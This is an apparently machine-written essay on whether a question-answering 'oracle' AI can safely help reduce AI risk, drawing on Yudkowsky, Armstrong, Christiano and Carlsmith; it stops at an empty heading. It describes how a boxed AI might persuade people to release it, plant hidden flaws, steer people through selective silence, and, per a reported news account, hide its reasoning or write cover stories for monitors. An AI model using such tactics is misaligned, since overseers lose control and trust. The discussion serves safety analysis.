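# What a Restricted Question-Answering AI Could Safely Do to Reduce AI Risk

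## What a bounded oracle is and how an answer can do harm

In AI safety, an oracle is an AI that can affect the world only by answering questions. It has no control over machinery, no bank account and no internet connection. The philosopher Nick Bostrom coined the name, according to *Oracle AI*, a reference page on the forum LessWrong. *Thinking inside the box* (Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom, 2012) concludes that an oracle might be safer than an unrestricted AI but remains potentially dangerous.

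A bounded oracle is an oracle with a further limit on its answers. For example, it may be allowed to answer only yes or no, only with a probability, or only questions about mathematics. If an AI far more capable than people might pursue its own goals, limiting it to filling in a blank seems to make it acceptably safe. But other developers will keep building AIs without such limits, and a bounded oracle may not help protect people from them. The dispute is therefore over whether any question is both safe and useful to ask a bounded oracle.

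### Oracles, agents and limits

Bostrom's example of a narrow oracle is a pocket calculator, according to Katja Grace's reading-group summary *Superintelligence 15*. It beats every human at arithmetic and does nothing else. An agent, by contrast, is a system that chooses actions to bring about outcomes. A chess engine is a small agent because it picks whichever move brings it closer to winning.

*The Scientist AI* (Fornasiere, Richardson and colleagues, 2026), a design overview from the non-profit laboratory LawZero, breaks agency into three parts: affordances (the actions open to a system), goal-directedness and intelligence. A scale can only display weights, while a language model with internet access can send emails, query databases and run code. Calling a system an oracle specifies only its affordances. An oracle can still be strongly goal-directed and select its answers for their effects,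 as a chess engine selects moves, so restricting its affordances does not by itself make it safe.

A misaligned system pursues goals that its developers and users did not intend. *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor* (Bengio, Richardson and colleagues, 2026) describes the symptom of misalignment as outputs that systematically steer decisions towards unintended outcomes. An everyday example is a chatbot that praises a bad business plan because its training rewarded answers people liked.

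A bounded oracle is like a weather service that reports only the percentage chance of rain. LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI* gives an example of this kind, in which the input is the statement "It will rain in Montreal on 1 January 2030" and the output is 0.05.

Designers can limit an oracle in several ways, most obviously by restricting the length of its answers. A yes or no carries one bit of information, and a choice among 1,024 answers carries ten. Armstrong's companion paper, *Risks and mitigation strategies for Oracle AI*, suggests allowing only "yes", "no" or "undetermined", which would greatly slow any attempt by the oracle to persuade people to release it. Each extra digit or question weakens this limit. A thousand yes-or-no answers add up to about 125 characters of text, enough for a sentence or two.

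Designers can also limit which subjects users may ask about. Fornasiere and colleagues would bar questions about how agents behave, because asking what an expert chemist would do in the user's position is a roundabout way to ask for a recipe. Hiding facts from the machine is a weaker restriction. The companion paper warns that a superintelligent system could infer a great deal from the wording of the questions alone.

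Another possible limit is to reward the system in training for accuracy on the current question and never for anything that happens after someone acts on the answer. Finally, the owner can limit who may ask questions. Developers already open some frontier models only to approved parties at first, as Mattsson, Berker and colleagues (2026) note in *Fundamental Impossibility Results in AI Safety*.

Some of these limits are more reliable than others. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) distinguishes limits that rest on a design choice, such as a disabled network connection, from those that rest on the system's assumed inability or its habit of refusing. An output field that accepts only "yes" or "no" works regardless of the machine's goal. A reward scheme gives less assurance, since training may produce a system that pursues something other than the reward.

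Today's chatbots fall well outside the definition of a bounded oracle because they write at length on nearly any subject, for nearly anyone. Developers also train them on human ratings, which, as Bengio and colleagues point out, rewards an answer for its effect on the evaluator. AI agents are even further from the definition because they also act on files, accounts and websites. Evidence from either kind of system is therefore indirect. It can show what capable models do with words, but much less about how a system with a one-word output and different training would behave.

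A harmless oracle reduces AI risk only if its answers change what people do about other AI systems. For example, an answer might help a developer find a flaw before release, researchers learn how to make a system pursue what they intend, or a government catch a secret training run. The change also has to come before somebody builds the dangerous system. *Oracle*, a page on the AI alignment reference site Arbital, questions the usefulness of one very safe design, a machine that reports whether a theorem has a proof. Such a machine might be buildable, but "we can't see how to use that capability to save the world". A broader objection, which applies to every oracle, is that any answer useful enough to matter needs a dangerous machine to produce it.

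A safe oracle is still easier to describe than a safe autonomous AI, which is a decent reason to start with oracles. According to the companion paper, libertarians, communists and religious groups would each build a different "safe" autonomous AI, because each would put its own values in. All of them could accept that a safe oracle stays in the box and answers accurately, although this does not show that anyone knows how to train one.

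### Four ways an answer can do harm

An answer can do harm by manipulating the people who read it. *Safe Uses of AI Oracles* (Armstrong and O'Rourke, 2017) assumes a perfect box, but the oracle can still affect the world through what people read. In the paper's simple model, the oracle receives a question and picks one output from a list. At least one output would eventually lead the readers to release the oracle, whether by trickery, bribery, blackmail or a show of benevolence, and release brings the highest possible reward. Any system that maximises reward will therefore pick such an output. This conclusion follows directly from the assumptions, which are deliberately pessimistic because a design that is safe in this setting should be safe in milder ones.

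The companion paper recounts informal games in which Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on AI risk, played a boxed AI trying to persuade volunteers to let it out. The volunteers would earn $10 for keeping him in. He succeeded in three of five games, though the sample was tiny and the stakes were small. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, 2025) tested ordinary persuasion on a much larger scale, with 19 language models and 76,977 people. It found that training a model to persuade raised its persuasiveness by up to 51%, and prompting by up to 27%. According to LSE's summary, *Chatbots can influence political views, new study finds* (2025), arguments packed with information worked best, and the most persuasive arguments tended to be the least accurate.

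These conversations show that text alone persuades people and that training can make it more persuasive. They do not show that an oracle would try to persuade, because they were about politics and the researchers had set the models to persuade. They also suggest that short answers are somewhat safer, since one word cannot hold a dense argument. But an oracle that only names which research project to fund can still steer technology in a direction of its own over many answers.

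An answer can also be subtly wrong. The companion paper describes a hypothetical misaligned oracle that provides brilliant technology containing undetectable "poison pills". An honest oracle could do similar damage by accident. Bengio and colleagues call a predictor honest when it does not shape its answers to achieve particular effects, and their safety argument does not cover mistakes caused by too little data or computing power.

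Spot checks deal with part of this. The companion paper proposes that people test a random sample of answers, chosen after the oracle has given them, on questions that humans could solve with enough time. If a thousand such answers all pass, the error rate is very probably below about 0.3%. But a system that gave one false answer in a million, on the occasion that mattered, would pass the same test 99.9% of the time. The paper also suggests putting the same question to several different oracles that cannot communicate, since a false answer would then go unnoticed only if they all gave it.

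The third danger is the self-fulfilling prediction, which becomes true, or closer to true, because people read it. Armstrong and O'Rourke give the example of an oracle that predicts a stock will rise, which leads investors to bid up the price. LawZero's example is a footballer for Brazil who predicts that Brazil will lose, then throws the game to make the forecast accurate. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* (van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues, 2025) shows that such predictions can do harm without any cheating.

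Their example is hypothetical but medically realistic. A hospital gives radiotherapy to all its patients with end-stage cancer and wants to spare some of them the side effects. It builds a model that predicts six-month survival from tumour growth rate, then treats only patients with slow-growing tumours, who have the better outlook. But fast-growing tumours respond better to radiotherapy. In an illustration with invented numbers, 60% of the slow group and 40% of the fast group survive six months with treatment, compared with 55% and 20% without it. The new policy leaves survival at 60% in the slow group but cuts it from 40% to 20% in the fast group, which the model had already predicted would do badly. Because the gap between the groups has widened, the model separates survivors from non-survivors better than before, and a hospital that monitors only this measure would call the project a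 success.

A second result in the same paper is relevant to bounded oracles. In the setting van Amsterdam and colleagues study, if a model's probabilities match the outcomes both before and after doctors start using it, the model has changed nothing and is useless for decisions. A prediction that never affects what it predicts is safe from this problem, but only because it doesn't help anyone make better decisions.

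Finally, a correct answer can do harm if the reader misuses it. LawZero gives the example of asking whether doing X, Y and Z will yield at least 5 grams of a deadly toxin. A true answer would help a poisoner even if the oracle gave only a single number and did not try to manipulate the reader.

Mattsson and colleagues prove that, in one broad setting, even a clever oracle cannot find answers that help only the well-meaning. They model a defender and an attacker in a zero-sum game, where one side's gain is the other's loss. If A is the table of the defender's payoffs, and p and q are the two sides' probabilities of playing each move, the defender's best strategy is the p that maximises the minimum over q of pᵀAq, the payoff guaranteed against any opponent. Both players may be unable to find this strategy on their own. Once an oracle publishes it, the attacker can see which replies limit the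 defender to the guaranteed payoff, and can then find the best attack by solving a set of linear equations. Public advice that lets the defender play perfectly in every such game therefore does the same for an attacker with at least equal computing ability.

The theorem covers only perfect advice that both sides can read, so its result might be avoided by vetting the people who ask or by staying silent on some subjects. Mattsson and colleagues illustrate the second approach with a world that is in one of four equally likely states. Knowing the state helps only the defender in two of them and only the attacker in the other two. If the oracle always announces the state, the defender's average payoff is 1/2, the same as with no oracle. If it announces only the two states that favour the defender, the average rises to 3/4. This supports restricting subjects, provided somebody can tell in advance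 which side each subject favours. Neither approach stops an owner from misusing the power that good answers bring.

No single limit prevents all of these harms. A one-word answer leaves little room for persuasion but can still move a share price. Rewarding the oracle only for accuracy removes its incentive to manipulate, but doesn't prevent mistakes or stop someone from using an answer to poison people. Checking answers catches mistakes, but it makes a recipe for a toxin more dangerous because the recipe is more likely to work.

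### Which questions to ask

Much therefore depends on the choice of question. Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom distinguish predictions ("what would happen if") from problems ("how can we"). People who ask for a prediction supply the plan themselves, and the oracle reports a consequence. If they pose a problem instead, the oracle selects one plan from all those it can find, and that plan may have effects nobody thought to ask about. Predictions therefore seem safer, except where publishing the prediction changes the result.

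In either form, they prefer narrow, understandable answers that people can check independently and reverse if things go wrong. A design for a better bulldozer fits this description better than a plan for running the world economy. Engineers can read the drawings, build one machine, test it in a field and scrap it if it fails. The economic plan would affect everything at once, and there is no separate economy to test it on. A mistake may take decades to undo, and people may never trace it to the plan.

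Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom also consider an oracle limited to one domain less risky than a general one. This seems right for a domain like earth-moving equipment but not for virology, which is dangerous despite being narrow. They also suggest asking the oracle about AI security itself. Few subjects would be more useful, but a misaligned oracle would gain the most from a false answer about this one, so independent checking matters most here.

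Their preferences and the four routes to harm together give a short checklist for any proposed use:

1. Is the answer too short, or its form too fixed, to carry an argument or a hidden design?
2. Can people, or a simple program, confirm the answer without trusting the oracle?
3. Do the people who will act on it understand it?
4. If it turns out to be wrong, can they undo what they did?
5. Would the answer have been the same if nobody had read it?
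6. What could the worst person with access do with a true answer?
7. Would a true answer change what developers, researchers or governments do about dangerous AI, and soon enough?
8. Could they get the same answer about as quickly without the oracle?

A proposal that does poorly on one criterion may still be acceptable. For example, people might reasonably accept a yes-or-no answer they cannot check if acting on it takes few resources and they can reverse course. Accepting a three-hundred-page design they cannot check would be harder to justify, however useful it might seem.

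## The argument that useful answers require a dangerous oracle

The main case against bounded oracles comes from Eliezer Yudkowsky, who has made versions of it since 2008. It has four steps:

1. To reduce the danger from AI, an answer must make possible a pivotal act. This is Yudkowsky's term for an action that greatly improves humanity's prospects, such as stopping everyone from building an unsafe superintelligence.
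2. Only general, superhuman reasoning can produce such an answer. Otherwise people would have found it already.
3. A system that reasons this well is dangerous if it is misaligned, even if it can only answer questions.
4. An oracle that is safe because it is weak therefore cannot help.

Yudkowsky calls a system "passively safe" if, like a pocket calculator, it lacks the ability to do serious harm, so its safety doesn't depend on its goals. The four steps deal only with weak oracles. A developer could instead build a powerful oracle and restrict its answers enough to block all the harmful ones. Yudkowsky replies that such tight restrictions would also block all the useful ones.

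### Where the argument comes from

In *Dreams of Friendliness* (2008), Yudkowsky argues that an oracle has to decide what to learn, how to solve the problem and which of all possible sentences to return. He is answering people who like oracles because an oracle seems to need no goals, and who think of answering as a simple act, like telling someone that it is 7:30. Even that answer depends on a complicated brain, a well-made watch and the skill of turning to look at it. Yudkowsky concludes that an oracle must be very good at finding rare outcomes, and that anything so good at this is frightening if it doesn't share people's values. One of his examples of failure is an AI that fills the universe with tiny users who ask tiny, easy questions.

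Yudkowsky adds that some questions are as hard as the whole alignment problem. An oracle that could answer "What is the code of an AI that always does the right thing?" would already have to understand what people value, so asking it would save no work. In 2008 he argued that building an oracle is itself a hard alignment problem, not that it is impossible.

Powerful search does not necessarily make a system dangerous. A chess engine searches very hard, but only for good moves on the board. We would need evidence to know whether training could confine a general question-answerer in the same way, and Yudkowsky offers none in that essay.

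By 2016, in *Safe but useless*, Yudkowsky was also arguing that heavy restrictions remove the benefit. He compares the problem to scissors, which can do some damage if they are sharp enough to cut paper. Wrapping the blades in foam rubber makes them safe, but they no longer cut paper. They might still cut clay, but Yudkowsky wants anyone who defends them to name something very useful that cutting clay would achieve. His AI example is the theorem-reporting oracle mentioned earlier, which he accepts is probably completely safe. It seems fair to ask the person with the proposal for an example, though one good example would defeat the charge of uselessness.

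Yudkowsky's *AGI Ruin* (2022) explains why he thinks the example has to be so impressive. He argues that building something safe is not enough, because a sponge is safe but will not stop a competitor such as Facebook's AI laboratory from destroying the world six months later. He expects that two years after the leading developer gains the ability to destroy the world, five others will have it too. In his view, somebody therefore has to use a powerful AI to stop the others while there are still few of them. His example is "burn all GPUs", the chips on which AI systems run. He does not advocate this, but uses it as a slight overestimate of the power required. He then asks whether a given alignment proposal would work on a system that could do such a thing.

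He then claims that there are no "pivotal weak acts". A weak pivotal act would have to meet three conditions at once:

- An AI too weak to be dangerous could do it.
- It would stop every other developer from destroying the world a year later.
- People could not simply do it now, without the AI.

Yudkowsky thinks nothing meets all three, because the developers who don't want to be stopped are about as capable as the people who want to stop them. His evidence is mostly that people have looked for such an act and not found one. He would accept a powerful AI that did the job even if it might kill more than a billion people, as long as the chance of that was below 50%.

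### The AI that would only talk

Yudkowsky and Nate Soares apply the argument to a proposal in *What if AI companies only deploy their AIs for non-dangerous actions?* (2025), part of the online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. Years earlier, they had heard senior figures in AI suggest building an AI with strong rhetorical skills to convince politicians worldwide to ban dangerous AI development. The AI would only talk, so it would not need robots or a biology laboratory.

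Yudkowsky and Soares first object on ethical grounds that an AI this persuasive could convince almost anyone of almost anything, true or not. They also object on technical grounds. If one world leader went into a room with the AI and came out with completely different views, the other leaders would hear about it and refuse to go in. To succeed anyway, the AI would have to predict how people might react to each thing it could say, then choose what to say to reach a result that very few conversations would lead to. An AI that can do this must be able to think at least the thoughts that people can. It would probably also notice that it could pursue its own goals better outside its operators' control.

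They then pose a dilemma. If a good argument is enough to persuade world leaders, people should make it now. The two writers say that officials in Washington have repeatedly been more receptive than they expected. If persuading leaders takes much more than a good argument, then the ability to persuade them is dangerous.

The dilemma leaves out a third possibility, that leaders are open to good arguments but the best argument depends on evidence nobody has yet. For example, an oracle might suggest a test that exposes deception in an existing model. Researchers could run the test themselves and show officials the results. The oracle would need to know about AI models, but it wouldn't need to know about presidents or persuade anyone. Nobody knows whether an oracle could find such a test, but the dilemma doesn't rule it out.

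Yudkowsky and Soares argue that developers cannot restrict an AI's skill to one purpose, because they grow the AI through training and do not design its inner workings. Their comparison, which also appears in *AGI Ruin*, is that an AI trained to be very good at driving red cars will also drive blue cars. Similarly, an AI that has learned to persuade at a superhuman level has learned general reasoning that it can use for other things.

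The comparison works less well against a limit on output than against a safety plan that relies on the AI being unable to do something close to its job. Even if an oracle can make excellent plans, it cannot send them through a field that accepts only "yes" or "no". In *AGI Ruin*, Yudkowsky says that a sufficiently capable system could gain overwhelming power through "any medium-bandwidth channel of causal influence". A one-bit answer is hardly medium bandwidth, but elsewhere in the same list he counts any two-way channel with humans as enough for an AI that can treat people as machinery, so he may not think that short answers are safe in general.

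Yudkowsky and Soares also accuse their opponents of "a sort of shell game". When asked how a general AI could be safe, the defender proposes limiting it to a narrow domain such as proving theorems. When asked how that would save the world, the defender imagines an AI with no real limits and some unnamed theorem that changes everything. Yudkowsky and Soares suspect that narrow systems rarely matter much. The economy changed little when the computer Deep Blue surpassed humans at chess in the 1990s, whereas the far more general ChatGPT made people expect large changes.

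The charge is fair against anyone who has not said what question the oracle would answer. A proponent can meet it by specifying the question, the form of the answer and the people who will use it, then assessing danger and benefit for that same arrangement. Deep Blue is only one example of a narrow system. Another, AlphaFold 2, does little besides predict the shapes of proteins, and biologists have found it extremely useful. It has not stopped anyone from building a dangerous AI, but no one built or used it for that purpose.

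### One decisive act or many small ones

Andrew Critch, an AI researcher, agrees with Yudkowsky that no weak system could carry out a pivotal act, but disagrees that one actor has to change the world in one go. Critch (2022), in *Pivotal outcomes and pivotal processes*, gives the example of an "AI immune system", in which the internet is much more secure and a worldwide network of devices can send out electromagnetic pulses to shut down any equipment running a rogue AI. This would be a pivotal act if one institution imposed it on everyone, but Critch would call it a pivotal process if several states and companies each designed, built or installed a part of it.

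Critch thinks the process is safer because it changes the world piece by piece. He also thinks it is easier, because a laboratory that plans to burn its rivals' chips frightens them into racing ahead and has to hire people willing to violate other companies' property and other countries' borders. He does not predict that a pivotal process will succeed, since it requires states and companies to solve many coordination problems.

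Yudkowsky replied in the comments that the example sounds mild only because it is vague. Somebody would have to monitor every computer in the world, control the devices and decide what to do to countries that refused to take part. Another commenter compared the devices to missiles and asked what an American system would do about a rogue AI in China or Russia.

These are good objections to the immune system, which might take about as much force as burning GPUs, but they don't apply to a process made of more ordinary steps, such as better testing before release or tighter security at laboratories. Paul Christiano, who helped develop the method of training AI on human feedback, has such steps in mind when he writes in *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022) that no particular act needs to be pivotal to reduce the risk greatly. Aligned AI could advance alignment research and demonstrate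 convincingly that unaligned AI is dangerous. It could also use up the "free energy", roughly the unclaimed resources and opportunities that would otherwise let a rogue AI grow explosively.

Christiano also thinks the search for a single act leads to bad plans. In his view, a laboratory powerful enough to restrict computers worldwide could also dictate a new world order, so governments would rightly see it as a threat to their existence. He considers ordinary policy work more likely to succeed than Yudkowsky does. Christiano says he states most of these disagreements without argument, so they are better evidence that an informed person can reject the premise than that the premise is false.

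Answers from a safe oracle could each reduce the danger, even though very likely no single answer would remove it. Suppose that each of a hundred answers removes half a percent of whatever risk remains. Together they would cut the risk by about 39%, though nobody would call any of them pivotal. Carlsmith (2025), in *AI for AI safety*, calls this sort of thing a "pivotal act by a thousand cuts".

Yudkowsky's remark about Facebook's laboratory shows where this calculation could go wrong. If ten developers each had an independent 50% chance of causing a catastrophe, humanity would have about a 0.1% chance of avoiding one. If one careful developer halved its risk, that chance would rise only to about 0.15%. It would rise to 5.6% if all ten halved their risk, and to 50% if a treaty stopped nine of them. These numbers are invented and very pessimistic, but the pattern holds whenever there are many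 reckless developers. In that case, an answer that makes only its owner's AI safer achieves little compared with one that every developer can use or that helps governments restrain developers.

Small steps may also be too slow. Christiano agrees with Yudkowsky that catastrophically risky AI could exist soon and that there may not be much time between weak systems and very strong ones. Both also think "don't build powerful AI systems" is a difficult policy, because it requires a kind of international cooperation that has often failed even when the stakes were clear.

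### Does a useful answer take superhuman reasoning?

Yudkowsky's argument assumes that people would already have found any useful answer they could find themselves, but often they have not had the time. Checking ten million lines of code for security flaws, for example, may take only ordinary expert skill but a great many hours. An AI with the same skill and much more speed could finish before a rival released a dangerous system, when human experts could not. The condition that people cannot "just go do that right now" is therefore easier to meet than Yudkowsky suggests. The harder condition is that the answer must stop every other developer, which again assumes a single decisive act.

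Christiano expects AI to be useful well before it is catastrophically dangerous. He expects it to generate ideas, spot problems with them and propose changes, at first in a small way. He thinks that by the time AI can double the pace of AI research, it can also greatly speed up alignment research, but he concedes that this does not eliminate the problem. Yudkowsky and Soares object more fundamentally that an AI able to do alignment research would already need to be aligned.

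People may be able to use an answer without superhuman reasoning, even if finding it required such reasoning. Christiano says that in almost every area of research and development, checking a result is much easier than producing one. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that it would be hard to tell whether an AI's blueprints for a radical new technology were safe to build. Both seem right about their own examples. A programmer can confirm a reported software flaw in an afternoon by triggering it, but nobody can establish that quickly that an unfamiliar machine has no hidden function. A bounded oracle that gave only easily checked answers would avoid much of the objection, as long as those answers covered something important.

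### Carlsmith's sweet spot

How dangerous a capable AI is also depends on what people have done to contain it. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith describes a "sweet spot" in AI development where two conditions hold: frontier AI is capable enough to radically improve the way people handle AI risk, and it has no realistic way to disempower humanity, given the countermeasures in place. He adds that better countermeasures widen the sweet spot. Tight limits on an oracle's answers are one such countermeasure, so a system that would be too dangerous as an agent might still fall inside the sweet spot as a restricted oracle. Carlsmith also notes that an AI may meet the second condition because it isn't enough of an agent to seek power at all.

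The idea matters because Carlsmith expects two feedback loops to compete. In one, AI speeds up AI research, which produces more capable AI. In the other, people use AI they can already control to improve safety, which lets them use more capable AI safely. The safety loop has to outpace the capability loop or hold it back. He writes that some strategies of this kind aim to reach the sweet spot, stay there as long as possible and use AI to do a huge amount of safety work. He sees no decisive argument for waiting until then to restrain AI development, because earlier restraint might make later restraint easier.

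Christiano gives a reason to expect some such period. He argues that training favours systems that do impressive things, so slightly weaker AIs will have shown what they can do before any AI can use new technology to overpower people. Yudkowsky expects much sharper jumps in capability.

Carlsmith is not sure that people will benefit from the sweet spot. It may not exist, because any AI able to help that much can also take over. It may exist, but developers may pass through it too fast. Or they may spend enough time there but fail to get useful work out of the AI. He lists three core objections to the whole approach:

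- People may be unable to tell good safety work from bad.
- An AI that wants power may sabotage safety work in particular, while doing other work well.
- An AI capable enough to help may already have a way to take control, which is Yudkowsky's argument again.

He also has practical worries. AI may gain the skills needed to automate AI research long before those needed for safety work, there may be too little time left, and companies may put their money elsewhere. He writes that a plan to race to the brink and brake at the last second "justifiably" invites scepticism.

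Limits on an oracle's answers mostly help with the third objection. Answers that people can check help with the first two, which is one reason to prefer a checkable paragraph to an uncheckable "yes".

The sweet spot may also differ between tasks. Carlsmith suggests that helping people coordinate might take less capability than alignment research. A commenter on his essay objected that he treats capability as a single quantity, and that humanity's survival depends on every developer staying within safe limits, not just one. Carlsmith replied that he had simplified deliberately. This simplification matters for oracles because a system could be superhuman at mathematics but mediocre at manipulating people. Yudkowsky's argument could therefore apply to persuading politicians but not to finding software flaws.

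### The evidence from late 2026

METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models, reviewed a claim by the AI company Anthropic that, as of July 2026, its models carried a low risk of catastrophe through misalignment. In *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed as their best guess, but mainly because the models had limited capabilities. They gave less weight to Anthropic's safeguards and alignment training, and did not think its evidence could rule out misalignment with confidence. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, likewise says METR doubted the method but agreed that the risk is low. METR's review was fairly light and based only on Anthropic's internal report.

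The verdict fits the second condition of the sweet spot, that AI cannot yet overpower people. But this kind of safety lasts only while AI's capabilities remain limited. The first claim in the misalignment section of Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) is that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities. Anthropic lists as a limitation that relevant capabilities might change suddenly with scale.

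Some evidence also supports the first condition, that AI can already help a great deal. In November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the July models posed a low catastrophic risk, but found it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's early-warning threshold for automated research and development. A company can use that ability to build stronger AI as easily as safer AI, so it contributes to both of Carlsmith's loops. Outsiders cannot judge this for themselves because, according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative.

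More recent models look worse. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026), a 24 November report for the news site Axios, draws on more than two dozen sources familiar with the companies' internal debates. They told Mills that both companies have unreleased models far more powerful than their public ones, and that these have been difficult, if not impossible, to contain or control in internal tests. Some insiders think the problem is fixable, while others say companies should stop training new models entirely. According to Mills, internal models do not yet far surpass people in virtually every field.

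This account comes from unnamed people, and a model that can break out of a test environment is still far from being able to overpower humanity. But METR's verdict concerned models from 15 July, more than four months before the Axios report. The two accounts are consistent with a sweet spot that lasts for months rather than years, which is one of Carlsmith's worries. Developers also may not be able to tell when they leave it. Cotra writes in *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (2026) that there are no settled methods for measuring whether AI systems might try to seize control, and that it is hard to put a confident limit on the risk even over a few months.

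The Axios report describes general models, so the trouble in containing them is weak evidence about a bounded oracle that can only return a number. However, sources told Mills that the most advanced internal models sometimes hide their reasoning, or write a "cover story" to satisfy the people monitoring them. A model that does this could also give misleading answers as an oracle.

Some insiders want the companies to keep their strongest models to themselves and give outsiders access only through products for fields such as science and mathematics. An Anthropic spokesperson told Mills, "Keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe." The same problem affects any bounded oracle made from a powerful general model, because limits on what users receive don't restrict what the model does during training and testing, before it has any users.

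Mills reports that an Anthropic mathematician used an unreleased research version of the company's Claude model to present a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, which mathematicians had failed to prove for more than 150 years. Mathematicians can check the proof, so nobody has to trust the model to accept the result.

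## Proving theorems that people have chosen

Yudkowsky wrote a dialogue that ends with the theorem-reporting oracle he considers safe but useless. In it, a character named Alice wants to build an AI that only answers questions. Another character, Bob, keeps finding ways it could do harm, so Alice adds more restrictions.

### How Alice and Bob reach a one-bit oracle

Bob first argues that if the developers get the AI's goals wrong, the AI may pursue a goal other than answering questions, and that "do nothing except answer questions" is hard to define precisely. He adds that restrictions also limit how much an AI can help. An AI that could build its own nanotechnology might protect people from other AIs, at least for a while, and an oracle probably could not. An oracle that was only 0.01% safer than such a machine would therefore be a worse choice.

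Alice thinks the gain in safety would be much larger, because they could seal the oracle in a chamber on the Moon with no robot arms and only a radio link for its answers. Bob points out that currents in the AI's circuits affect the radio signal, so the AI might learn to send its own messages. Alice then suggests running the AI inside three layers of simulation and telling it nothing about its hardware. Bob says it can still manipulate whoever reads the answers. Alice proposes not telling it about humans, but Bob replies that it may work out a great deal from its own code.

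Alice next limits the AI's answers to a few bits. Bob notes that the AI could still pass on information through its choice of when to answer, so she fixes the time. He then wonders what use a few bits would be. Alice suggests asking which of two policies is better, but Bob thinks a misaligned oracle would pick whichever one helped a future hostile AI. In her last proposal, people choose a theorem, the AI tries to prove it, and a simple program checks the proof. The program outputs 1 if the proof is valid and 0 otherwise, and thermite then destroys it. Bob agrees that this might work.

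The result is a Zermelo-Fraenkel provability oracle. Zermelo-Fraenkel set theory is a set of basic assumptions, or axioms, from which mathematicians can derive nearly all ordinary mathematics. A formal proof is a list of lines, each of which is either an axiom or follows from earlier lines by a fixed rule. For example, one rule allows the line "B" after the lines "A" and "if A, then B". A proof checker confirms that every line follows the rules, which takes no insight even if mathematicians needed a century to find the proof.

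### What a "yes" guarantees and what silence hides

People can trust a "yes" from this machine without knowing anything about the AI's goals. Whether a theorem has a proof depends only on the axioms and the rules, not on the oracle. If the axioms are consistent, even a clever, hostile oracle cannot make a correct checker accept a false theorem.

People learn much less from a 0. There may be no proof, the oracle may have failed to find one, or it may have found one and withheld it. Asking for a proof of the opposite statement as well helps a little, since a "yes" to that would show that the theorem is false. But the oracle may prove neither statement, and this would not show that it was withholding a proof, because Kurt Gödel showed in 1931 that any consistent axiom system strong enough for arithmetic leaves some statements that it can neither prove nor disprove.

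An oracle that can choose when to stay silent can also steer people. Suppose engineers have 20 designs for a safety device, all of which provably meet their requirements. A misaligned oracle could give a proof only for the one design with a weakness that the requirements don't cover. Twenty questions with provable answers allow about a million patterns of "yes" and silence, so choosing the pattern gives the oracle as much influence as choosing from a list of a million options, even though every "yes" is true.

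A 2022 forum proposal for this type of oracle describes such silence as a potentially fatal obstacle and offers two partial remedies. People could replace an AI they suspected of withholding answers, but to spot this they would need to know roughly how hard each question was. They could also decide in advance what to ask after each possible answer. That would stop the oracle from steering their questions away from the plan, but they would need to complete the plan before seeing any answers.

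### Finding a theorem worth proving

Bob says the finished machine works but is useless. Alice says they could ask it whether the Riemann hypothesis is provable, and Bob asks how that would save the world. She suggests it might advance mathematics further than people could in two hundred years. Bob is not persuaded, because people often defend a project they enjoy by saying it contributes to a big pool of knowledge.

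Bob speaks as a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, where Yudkowsky works on AI risk. He says that researchers there very rarely know exactly which theorem they want without also knowing whether it is true, and never for more than about a week. If they had owned Alice's machine from the start, he says, some fields of mathematics would be decades ahead, but theirs would be ahead by only a week or a month, because most of their work is thinking up the theorems.

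Alice then asks whether the oracle could suggest theorems too. For example, it might outline a tiling agent, an AI that can build a successor and be confident that the successor will keep its goals. Bob now worries that the oracle would hide some deadly trick in the outline. The checker can confirm that a conclusion follows from the definitions, but not that the definitions describe an AI that anyone should build. An oracle that writes the definitions could influence future AI in many ways, which all of Alice's restrictions were meant to prevent.

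The 2022 proposal tries to make the oracle more useful without giving it this freedom. It relies on interactive proofs, in which the oracle answers a series of random challenges from a checking program. For example, a colour-blind man can test a friend's claim that two balls, which look identical to him, have different colours. He hides the balls behind his back, tosses a coin to decide whether to swap them, and asks her whether he did. If the balls are the same colour, she can only guess, and she has less than one chance in a million of being right 20 times in a row. If she is right every time, he can be almost certain that the colours differ.

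Computer scientists have proved that a fast checker can use interactive proofs to confirm the answer to any problem that needs only a reasonable amount of memory, even if solving it would take an extremely long time. One such problem is finding perfect play in many board games, scaled up to boards of any size. (Formally, the class of problems with such proofs, IP, equals PSPACE.)

Interactive proofs would also let people extract a whole design without leaving the AI any choice. People would write a precise specification, then ask for the shortest design that meets it or, if several are equally short, the first of those in alphabetical order. Only one design fits that description, and they could recover it bit by bit with questions such as "Is there a design of this length that meets the specification and starts with 0?"

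The proposal's candidate for a pivotal act is nanotechnology. The laws of physics are mathematical, so somebody might be able to specify a molecular machine and a process for making it. The proposal's author was unsure whether this was possible, and thought that more obvious uses, such as finding software flaws, would bring money and power but not be pivotal. An oracle that cannot choose between designs cannot plant a weakness in one. However, the shortest design that meets the specification may still do something terrible that nobody thought to forbid.

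In *What if AI companies only deploy their AIs for non-dangerous actions?*, Yudkowsky and Soares reply to this kind of plan by asking what statement the AI could prove that would stop the next AI from acquiring a biology laboratory and "ruining the future". "I am safe to use" can't be that statement, because it is an English sentence and not a mathematical one. They argue that if people knew with mathematical precision what it meant for a huge mass of computations to be safe, people would understand intelligence so well that they could probably skip the proof and design a safe AI. Some defenders have told Yudkowsky and Soares that a worldwide regime should permit only AIs that send proofs to checkers. They accept that this might work, but the regime would then be protecting people, and the AI's proofs would contribute nothing.

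Nobody has written down the crucial statement, but the claim that a precise definition would make the proof almost unnecessary seems too strong. Mathematicians have had a precise statement of the Riemann hypothesis since 1859, and proving it remained extremely hard. Engineers could likewise define a safety property exactly and still not know how to build a program that has it.

### What the Riemann proof changed

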